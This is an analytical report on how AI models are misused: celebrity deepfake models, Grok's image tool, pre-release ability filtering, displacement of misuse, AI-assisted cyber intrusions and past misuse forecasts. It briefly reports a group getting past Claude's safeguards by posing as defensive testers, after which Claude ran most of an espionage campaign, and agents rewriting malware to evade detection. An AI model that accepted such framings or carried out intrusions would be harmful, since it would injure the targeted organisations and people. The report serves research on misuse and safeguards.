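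The number of models meant for sexual pictures is harder to determine. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" but only 0.2% as "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some hid what their models were for. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women and 14 depicted people who work in pornography, which also hints at sexual use. But download counts don't measure how many deepfakes people made, and nobody can count the pictures that people generate on their own computers.

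Most people who used these models didn't need to know how to make one. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" models, which averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. Once a few motivated people close a capability gap and share the result, misuse becomes easy for everyone else. Mass cyberattackers share exploits in much the same way.

The uploaders made little money from these models. Users could tip them in Civitai's virtual currency, but Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models together had earned about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Status may have been a stronger motive. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes a Civitai leaderboard that ranked the makers of celebrity models.

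Civitai also let users offer payment for a model or picture they could not make themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for add-on files, which the buyer could reuse, and 30% were for single images. The researchers confirmed that 323 requests (6.7%) were for depictions of real people. Of these, 289 were for depictions of women and 31 for depictions of men. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but a buyer who receives a model of an actress can use it to make sexual images even if the request didn't mention them.

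Buyers offered an average of $6.00 for sexual requests, most of which did not involve real people, and $5.30 for other requests, although some may have paid more privately. Lack of skill was not much of a barrier, because someone who didn't know how to train a model could get a custom one for a few dollars.

Better general models still made a difference, probably by making it quicker and cheaper to meet a demand for depictions of real people that had existed for years. In August 2024 the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model that produced better pictures and was cheap to customise. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. Of the customised versions of Flux that Hawkins and colleagues checked, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7.3% for Stable Diffusion, an older family of models.

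### Capable models with little recorded misuse

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, all the misuse described in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The report describes no one using the more capable Fable or Mythos classes for fraud, propaganda or hacking. Given the trouble people take to build an ability, we might have expected attackers to rush to the most capable models.

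For Mythos, restricted release is probably a sufficient explanation, since a criminal would have had to join one of the selected organisations, deceive Anthropic or steal access. Lack of demand is not a convincing explanation, because spies and extortionists were running hacking campaigns with the weaker Claude models in the same period.

Fable, by contrast, was open to the public, but only from June, so attackers had it for at most three of the nine months the report covers. Investigators also need time to notice and understand a campaign. The surge in AI abuse videos took up to six months to become visible after better models came out, so finding no cases after three months is weak evidence that attackers avoided Fable.

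Safeguards could also explain the absence. Anthropic says the safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and Fable passes queries on some topics to a weaker model. Passing queries on may affect how misuse is recorded as well as how much occurs. If a weaker model handles a hacker's request to Fable, and Anthropic classifies cases by the model that handled them, the case would not count as misuse of Fable.

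Price may discourage some attackers, but not those who use stolen access keys, as some hackers in Anthropic's report did. Attackers who pay have little reason to buy a better model if a cheaper one is good enough, just as mass attackers had little reason to replace exploits that still worked.

Finally, some misuse may have gone undetected. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A careful attacker might evade all of these. But Anthropic did catch the distillation case, so it can detect at least some misuse of the newest models. It also chose the most notable cases for its report, and a break-in carried out with Mythos would have been very notable, although the company has commercial reasons not to publicize one.

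The existing evidence can't show whether misuse cases involving Fable are rare because the model is new or because its safeguards work. A report covering its first full year would help. Cases should start to appear if attackers hadn't yet got round to using it, but should stay rare if the safeguards are effective, even as attackers become familiar with the model.

### Grok's image tool

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025 it became able to edit pictures, and users soon found that it would undress people in photographs. Anyone could reply to a woman's post, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and see the result publicly underneath.

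Fontana and colleagues explain that somebody who wanted to publish a sexual deepfake previously had to find a tool, give it pictures of the target, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere, whereas Grok combined these steps in a single public reply. Nudify apps could already make such pictures, so Grok mainly saved time and effort. In terms of the attacker's choice, Δp barely changed for somebody who already knew about the apps, while Δc rose. Since neither the basic ability nor the demand was new, Grok is unusually good evidence of how ease affects misuse.

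However, demand may have grown, because each public request showed the idea to other users, some of whom might never have looked for a nudify app. Victims were also easy to find because their photographs were already on X.

There are only estimates of how many images Grok made. Bryant, in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, gives a rate of more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour at one point, close to the estimate that Booth cites. At that rate, Grok would have produced a million in under a week, which is consistent with an estimate of millions within weeks by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

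Grok's safeguards seem to have been weak from the start. Vergnolle cites press reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X produced three reports without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

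The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that X Corp. and xAI launched the tool without proper safeguards and broke federal privacy law. The companies disagreed. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had also recommended that they suspend the tool until it was safe, but according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, they refused and he had no power to force them.

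European regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's regulator, opened a case in January. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no finding yet on whether X broke its duties over illegal content. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, notes that Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by 3 December.

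Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November, claiming that the weak safeguards were a way to attract users. She also notes that Musk praised a spike in X's user growth during the scandal. That growth doesn't show how many people came to X to make deepfakes, and no court has yet ruled on the states' claim.

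In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* points out that the restriction covered all users, but only in places where such pictures are illegal.

Fontana and colleagues began collecting data about a month later, repeatedly sampling Grok's most recent public replies from 19 February to 27 March. They obtained 50,041 conversations in which Grok had generated an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as possible sexual deepfakes, and a researcher checked each one by hand. The researcher confirmed that in 1,526 conversations, 3.05% of the full sample, a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery and Grok had supplied it. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding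 them lowers the share to 2.94%. The daily share varied, peaking slightly above 6%, but the misuse continued throughout.

The restrictions therefore did not end the misuse. They probably reduced it, since Dufresne said the number of images had fallen. Nobody can calculate by how much, because the hourly estimates from the first weeks count images, while the later study measures a share of public conversations. The study's sample also excludes anything people made with Grok in private.

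A small group of users made many of the later requests. Fontana and colleagues found that 170 of the 839 people responsible accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active alone for 20%. Banning those nine might have prevented a fifth of the recorded misuse, though they could have opened new accounts. Misuse could be even more concentrated than these figures suggest, because someone who appears only once in a sample may have made many other requests.

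### Removing an ability before release

xAI could restrict Grok after its release because the model ran on its own computers. The maker of an open-weight model can't do this once people have downloaded it, so it has to make any lasting change before the release. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The previous model had scored 33%.

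Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. Filtering cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The remaining gain may be largely a by-product of general improvement. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot gave the new model much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at general programming is likely to get better at attacking programs, even if its training data contains less about attacks.

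The lost points would hinder some attacks more than others. Suppose an attack requires three tasks like those in the test, and each must succeed on the first try. If the scores applied to each task independently, the unfiltered model would complete all three 74% of the time, the filtered model 53%, and the older model under 4%. Filtering would prevent more than a quarter of the successes, but the filtered model would still succeed about 15 times as often as the older model. Filtering makes less difference if the attacker can try each task twice, which raises the chance of completing all three to 97% without filtering and 90% with it.

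Filtering is harder to get around than a refusal, but someone could still restore the missing ability by fine-tuning, much as the makers of celebrity models taught image models new faces. A few skilled people could then share the result with everyone else. But there may be less demand for a hacking model than for celebrity models, and good training material may be harder to find than photographs of actresses.

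According to Maier, Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Even if it did, it is too early to look for an effect on real attacks, and investigators may struggle to find one later. Moonshot cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, and a would-be attacker who found it inadequate could switch to another model without leaving a trace.

### Does blocking one model move misuse to another?

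To measure displacement, investigators need to know how much misuse a safeguard stopped and how much of it reappeared elsewhere:

displacement rate = (misuse that moved elsewhere) / (misuse stopped at the original source).

If a ban stops 100 people from making deepfakes on one website and 30 of them start again on another, the displacement rate is 30%, and the other 70 have stopped. Researchers rarely have both numbers, partly because companies don't track the people they turn away.

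The closest thing to a measurement comes from Civitai, which banned paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024. It enforced the ban poorly, and Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests afterwards. The ban also did not stop people from uploading models, and uploads of celebrity models jumped that same month. The release of Flux may have hidden any effect of the ban, but paid requests were never a large part of the supply. The researchers found 323 such requests in more than 15 months, far fewer than the number of celebrity models uploaded in December 2024 alone.

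In May 2025 Civitai extended the ban to the whole website. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* had earlier counted 33,804 models of real people there, close to the number that Hawkins and colleagues found. It cites an investigation suggesting that about 5,000 models moved to Hugging Face after the ban. If the ban removed all 33,804, about 15% reappeared on Hugging Face.

This probably underestimates displacement, because other models may have moved to websites that the investigators did not check. The models that moved may also have been the most popular ones. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the top 100 models made up 0.3% of the total but received almost 10% of the downloads. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could also keep using it. But new users might have had more trouble finding one, which could have reduced casual misuse even if committed users were unaffected.

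Consistent enforcement can keep a particular kind of model off a website. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there intended to produce photorealistic pictures of children. The blocked uploaders may have gone elsewhere, but they could not offer these models to Civitai's large audience.

It is unclear how well legal bans work. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study of three forums where people make sexual deepfakes, which found that a new American regulation did not suppress activity. Forum members are probably among the people most committed to making deepfakes, so the result may not apply to a teenager who acts on impulse. The Chinese user who went ahead with a propaganda campaign after ChatGPT refused to help was also unusually hard to deter, because he had a large staff and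 other models. People who used Grok only because it was readily available may well have given up when it refused, although no study has followed them.

The quality of the alternatives also limits displacement. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos came disproportionately from a small number of open-weight models, which people obtained through a few websites. It concluded that the companies involved can shape later misuse through their decisions about filtering and distribution. Blocking the leading models should stop some people altogether if the next-best ones are clearly worse or harder to use, but most will probably switch if a good substitute is easy to get.

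X could measure this better than anyone, because it restricted Grok in some countries and not in others. It could compare how many people stopped asking for sexual deepfakes in each group, and whether those who stopped began posting fakes made with other tools. Researchers could make a similar comparison using the European Union's ban on nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026. They could count visits to nudify websites from inside and outside the EU before and after the ban, though users who hide their location would make the ban look more effective than it was.

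## Which stages of a cyberattack are handed to AI

People who break into company networks work in secret, so the best evidence of which tasks they hand to AI comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic and Google have published reports on what they saw. The reports cover a period in which attackers went from having models write programs to having them carry out parts of the attack.

### From research to theft

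An attacker usually starts by researching who works at a company, what software it runs and which of its computers can be reached from the internet. The attacker then prepares tools such as malware (harmful software) or a website resembling the company's. To get in, the attacker may trick an employee into giving up a password, buy a stolen one, or exploit a flaw the company hasn't fixed.

The first computer the attacker reaches may hold nothing worth stealing, so he finds out what accounts and machines exist, tries to gain administrator privileges, and moves from one computer to the next (lateral movement). Meanwhile, he has to avoid security software and keep a way back in. Finally, he copies the data out or does damage, for instance with ransomware.

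These stages make different demands on a model. An attacker can test malware on their own computer as often as they like, without anyone noticing if it crashes. Inside a victim's network, the model has to react to systems it has never seen, and a clumsy command may set off an alarm. An intrusion needs every stage to succeed, so if models are weak at this one, better malware would do little to raise an attacker's chance of completing the whole intrusion unless a person takes over inside the network.

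### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest published count of what attackers ask a model to do. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The sample leaves out accounts banned for the same reason that lacked enough detail to classify.

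For each account, the researchers summarised the activity, picked out the attacker's methods and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The catalogue groups specific techniques into 14 broad categories called tactics. The matching produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The table shows how many accounts used Claude for some of the main activities. One account can be counted under several activities.

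| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Hiding from defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing tools | 69.0% |
| Developing malware in particular | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

More than ten times as many accounts used Claude for tool development (574) as for lateral movement (54). Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of all observations (about 97). Lateral movement, gaining privileges, copying data out and causing damage together made up 8.7%. Attacks on companies' rented cloud computers and on the central directories that hold their user accounts were also less common than Guru and colleagues expected from real intrusions.

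They then compared the first six months with the second. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. The mix of activities changed less. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data out of a network by 6.2%.

Guru and colleagues do not say whether these four figures are relative changes or percentage points. If 10% of the accounts had looked up a victim's user accounts in the first half of the year, a relative rise of 8.9% would bring the share to 10.9%, but a rise of 8.9 percentage points would bring it to 18.9%. The figures may also refer to observations instead of accounts. The researchers call the shift subtle, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

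### Why the later stages were rare

One possible reason is that models were better at writing code than at working in live networks. The small shift towards work inside networks fits this, since models improved during the year. But inability can't be the whole explanation, because a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for lateral movement and theft in real networks, in a campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, well within the study period.

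About 80% of the accounts also used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands as well as write text. The accounts limited to ordinary conversation had similar risk scores to the rest. Most of the attackers probably lacked scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it carry the results of one stage into the next. For these attackers, the capability gap was in the whole system, even if the model itself was good enough.

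Another possibility is that few attackers reach the later stages, with or without AI. If only 100 of the 832 had got into a network, the 54 who used Claude for lateral movement would be more than half of those who had the chance. Guru and colleagues do not report how many got in. The 55.9% who collected data from a computer may not all have done so, because somebody who asks Claude to write a program that steals files could be counted in this category before infecting anyone.

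The sample may also exaggerate the contrast. Nearly anyone who has Claude write a hacking program counts as developing tools, whereas lateral movement is a fairly narrow activity. An attacker who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the network by hand, or with another company's model, would be counted only under tool development. Claude may also have refused some requests for help inside a victim's network, and attackers it refused early may have left too little detail for the study to include them.

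The scoring method matters more for the rise in risk. The score adds up how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or potential impact was. Guru and colleagues added these because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing, for example if someone had built working malware but had no known victim. However, adding them means an inexperienced user who creates a dangerous program by accident can also receive a substantial score, even though an accident isn't misuse.

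The score also gives activities inside a network some of its heaviest weights, which partly explains why the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. When the researchers removed technical skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96). The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on judgements of skill, but this doesn't test the weights for different activities.

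Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. A small change in scores could also change that share a lot if many accounts were just below the line for medium risk. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of growing danger than it first appears.

The tenfold gap between tool development and lateral movement is harder to explain by the sample alone. The most likely explanation combines the first two: everyone who plans an intrusion has to prepare, only some get in, and most of those who did had no system that could carry out the next stage for them. If so, attackers should use AI more in the later stages as such systems become easier to obtain.

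### What Google saw from 2025 to 2026

Google sees a different set of attackers, because it runs the Gemini models and its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins at other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described five malware families with new AI features; two of the families were still experimental. One of the experimental programs, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it, but it could not yet break into anything.

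PROMPTSTEAL, by contrast, was already in use against Ukraine by the Russian state hackers known as APT28. It was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program prompted an open-weight model for commands to gather documents, then ran whatever came back. Hackers normally write such commands into the malware themselves, so the model probably saved APT28 little work.

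State-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China used Gemini at every stage of their attacks, but mostly for advice. One group linked to China asked about lateral movement and about kinds of cloud system it didn't know well. Google judged that such help made attackers more productive without giving them new abilities. But when an Iranian group asked for help with a program, it gave Gemini the address of its own control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

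Criminals' advertisements also pointed to the early stages. Almost every notable AI tool on sale in the underground forums that Google monitored offered help with phishing. This suggests that sellers saw plenty of demand for help with gaining initial access, though they may also have advertised phishing because models already did it well.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) covered the last quarter of 2025 and found much the same pattern. State-backed hackers used models to study targets and write phishing messages and code. One unidentified group used Gemini to search for particular email addresses, and Google soon saw it send phishing messages to all of them. Google had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities". It had found an advertisement for a tool that could supposedly create autonomous agents, but no evidence that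 attackers were using the advertised capabilities.

By then, Anthropic had exposed a campaign in which AI agents did most of the work. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since each company sees its own customers best, but Google may first see a practice months after it began elsewhere.

By May, attackers were giving AI harder work. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google suspected a model had been used because the exploit contained textbook-style comments and an invented severity score. Several criminals had planned to use it in a mass attack, but Google found it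 first and may have prevented that.

Google said that leading models were good at spotting contradictions in a program's logic but struggled with the complicated rules large companies use to control who can access what. An attacker inside a corporate network has to deal with these rules, so Google's account supports the view that models were weaker in the later stages of an attack.

Some attackers had nevertheless begun to use agents against real targets. A group with suspected links to China used them to look for and check weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that, after the break-in, sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Still, Google found that attackers, like ordinary users, most often used models for research and troubleshooting.

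The September report described a much faster operation. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, criminals took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that captured thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys. They used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions they had prepared in advance. The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they came up. The criminals ran the operation from an organisation's cloud computers, which made the traffic look legitimate.

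SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the criminals as TeamPCP, a group that had been tampering with widely used open-source software since March. It also describes a Chinese-linked group that used models to profile targets, translate phishing messages, write malware and troubleshoot commands after breaking in. At that last stage, the models' role still resembled the advisory one Google had described in 2025.

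The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that another Chinese-linked group is suspected of running an open-weight model on cloud computers it had broken into, where no model provider could monitor it. If capable attackers increasingly do this, Google's and Anthropic's records will miss a growing share of serious misuse.

In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack to run from start to finish without a person. The system, which the analysts named exploit_agent, compared popular software before and after each security update to identify the flaw that the update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and used it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The targets seem to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education.

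Google drew its conclusions from a server that the attackers had left exposed, where a note in one file described the system as a pilot. The files are good evidence that the attackers had automated the steps from a published update to a break-in, but weaker evidence that nobody intervened afterwards. The server also held scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, along with stolen data that somebody presumably planned to use.

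*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the new tools "trade stealth for velocity", since they leave traces that make them easier to catch. A criminal who attacks thousands of websites can accept this if a few break-ins make enough money to cover the rest, but a spy who wants to stay inside one ministry's network for a year can't. Poor stealth may therefore hold back espionage for longer than theft.

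Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws, and August could be an exception. More output also doesn't always mean more attacks. Within days of two security updates in October, hundreds of supposed exploits for the repaired flaws appeared, and most were probably AI-generated and didn't work.

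Over the year, the tasks described in Google's reports moved from writing and research to finding flaws, and then to carrying out break-ins. We would expect this order if misuse followed ability. But each report focuses on what is new, so the series shows when a practice appeared much better than it shows how common it became.

### What people still did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first public account of a model doing most of the work in an intrusion campaign. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, lists about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Chinese group behind the campaign got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing,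 and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own.

People made the decisions at four to six critical points in each attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, and only a few attempts succeeded. For 30 targets, that would be 120 to 180 human decisions. If the group needed 80% to 90% less labour per target and nothing else limited it, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. But the model's share of the work doesn't measure how much it contributes to success, because the decisions left to people may be the ones it would have got wrong.

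The campaign was unusual mainly because its operators had connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security-testing tools, so that Claude could run commands, examine the results and choose the next action. Most of the other banned accounts lacked this scaffolding. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

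By September 2026 this way of working had spread to every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated. The most extensive case involved attackers whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones.

The Russian-linked group used AI at every stage. Agents studied targets, set up phishing websites, sent phishing messages and watched for victims who responded. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks under the operators' direction, then helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If security software detected the group's malware, agents altered it until it escaped detection again. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise a piece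 of malware, because the attackers have to rebuild it. Agents could make that delay much shorter.

The operators made each targeting decision themselves and adjusted the agents' instructions when the results needed improving. Some routine tasks, such as renewing stolen access to email accounts, ran on a schedule without them. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

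The table compares these two campaigns with four other intrusion cases from Anthropic's September report.

| Attackers | Work done by AI | Work done by people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | 80–90% of the operation | Built the system and made four to six decisions per attempt | A few successes among about 30 targets |
| Russian-linked espionage group | Phishing, work inside networks, sorting stolen data, rebuilding malware | Chose targets and adjusted instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted |
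| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Set general goals and demanded payment | Over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking team that included two students | Continuous search for flaws, research on foreign governments | Developed the system and joined in some break-ins | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
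| Russian-speaking criminal group | Parallel searches for ways into AI companies | Defined the targets and the goal | About 30 companies attacked in four days |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Research, code review, building tools | Chose political targets and published stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

In all six cases, people decided what they wanted and whom to attack. Anthropic also found that people kept control over how to make money from stolen data and reviewed the results. These decisions depend on the attackers' own goals, so attackers have reasons to keep making them themselves even if a model could make them competently. Choosing a target takes little time compared with months of technical work, and a criminal who lets an agent negotiate a ransom risks losing the whole payment.

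Greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly let attackers work faster and pursue more targets at once. For example, attackers in one intrusion went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, although Anthropic does not say how long the same attackers would have taken without AI.

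The report makes no comparisons of this kind, so it is hard to check Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns not long ago needed many skilled operators. The judgement is plausible for the hacktivist, who built a searchable database of people connected with a political movement and apparently worked alone. It is less certain for the Chinese-speaking team, because one of the two students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. He might have managed a good deal without a model.

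### New ability, familiar goals

Google's first fully automated case came a year after the Chinese group showed that autonomous methods were possible, which suggests that ability alone doesn't determine when misuse appears. Part of the delay may reflect limits on what Google could see, but the other attackers also needed the scaffolding. The Chinese group built its own, while several of the criminals in Anthropic's September report used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which anyone can download and which supply much of the same software.

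ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security, spread particularly fast. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using it since at least August, and Markovic lists finance, government, healthcare and energy among the affected sectors. As with custom models of celebrities, a few skilled people built something that many others could then use. AI use became common in the later stages of an intrusion once ready-made software made it easy, some time after it had become possible. This happened without the most capable Claude models, which do not appear in Anthropic's intrusion cases.

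The attackers' aims and methods changed much less. The Russian-linked group spied on Ukraine, the ShinyHunters affiliates extorted companies, and North Korean hackers used AI to support their cryptocurrency thefts. Anthropic found attackers using stolen passwords, unpatched flaws and phishing, and no operation depended on a technique new to defenders. Google likewise concluded that intrusions still worked the same way, though their speed and scale had grown.

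Anthropic says this lowers attackers' costs while the possible payoff stays largely the same. If so, AI should lead attackers to targets that were previously not worth the effort, such as smaller companies with less to steal. Existing reports can't confirm this because they cover cases chosen for being notable, and a break-in at a small company seldom is. Insurers or police could check whether the typical victim is a smaller company than it was before public agent frameworks appeared.

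Access to AI models is also a new target for theft. Criminals can sell it, use it to run their own attacks at the victim's expense, and hide their activity among the legitimate customer's requests. The Russian-speaking group in the table had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. It then used the same methods against AI companies and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

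## How earlier forecasts of AI misuse turned out

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that attackers were unlikely to develop fully automated, advanced cyberattacks in that period. The attack that Google described in November 2026 makes this forecast look wrong, but the attackers exploited flaws that software makers had already repaired, so the attack may not count as "advanced". The NCSC did not define the term, and most other forecasts of AI misuse are even vaguer.

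Eight forecasts made between 2018 and 2025 are specific enough to compare. This section compares what the forecasters predicted, by when, and whether they reasoned from what AI would be able to do, what attackers wanted, or both. An error of kind means predicting a form of misuse that never appears or overlooking one that does. An error of timing means the misuse comes much earlier or later than expected, and an error of scale means there is much more or less of it than expected.

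### What the forecasters expected

The earliest forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues reasoned mainly from general properties of AI. Once a system can do a task, running more copies of it costs little, so more people can attack, they can attack more often, and they can target victims who were not worth the labour before. The paper illustrated this with 19 scenarios, from automated phishing to a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot. Brundage and colleagues stressed that the scenarios described what was likely if defences did not keep up, and were not definitive forecasts.

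In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released them in stages over nine months and found minimal evidence of misuse. Getting convincing messages out of the model consistently still took a lot of human supervision. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had a more specific worry, which was that the substantial threat would come when somebody offered an easy interface that unskilled people could use, though they could not say when that would be.

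In *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Caldwell and colleagues gave harm as much weight as feasibility. In February 2019 they brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government to consider crimes up to 15 years ahead. Small groups ranked each crime on the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. They sorted the crimes into seven columns, worth −3 to 3, with most crimes near the middle. Caldwell and colleagues averaged and standardised the results, then calculated

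score = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping it, harm + profit),

where min means the smaller of the two sums. A crime scored highly only if it seemed both likely to succeed and serious. Impersonation with fake audio or video came top. The rest of the highest group consisted of driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

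*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, estimated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of a cyberattack over the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to help most with phishing, especially for beginners, and hardly at all with moving through a victim's network. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. Its May 2025 assessment predicted that the most important development would be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws.

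The IWF and Google based their forecasts on misuse they could already see. The IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) warned that AI output would never again be as poor as it was then. By July 2024, IWF analysts had found a fully synthetic 18-second video that flickered and glitched. In *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* (2024), they predicted that lifelike videos would soon follow, as lifelike stills had. Dan Sexton, the charity's technology chief, expected illegal use to follow if mainstream video tools improved, according to Citi Newsroom.

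Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026*, published in November 2025, predicted that attackers' use of AI would go from the exception to the norm, that agents would automate more steps of an attack, and that criminals would clone the voices of executives and IT staff. Greenberg (2025) explains in *Preparing for Threats to Come* that Google bases its forecasts on trends it is already observing.

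| Forecast | Main prediction | Due by | Reasoned from | Kind | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Cheaper, better-targeted attacks; convincing fakes; attacks by robots | Early 2023 | Mainly ability | Right for fraud, fakes and hacking; little sign of robots | Fakes on time; AI-built exploits three years late | No figure |
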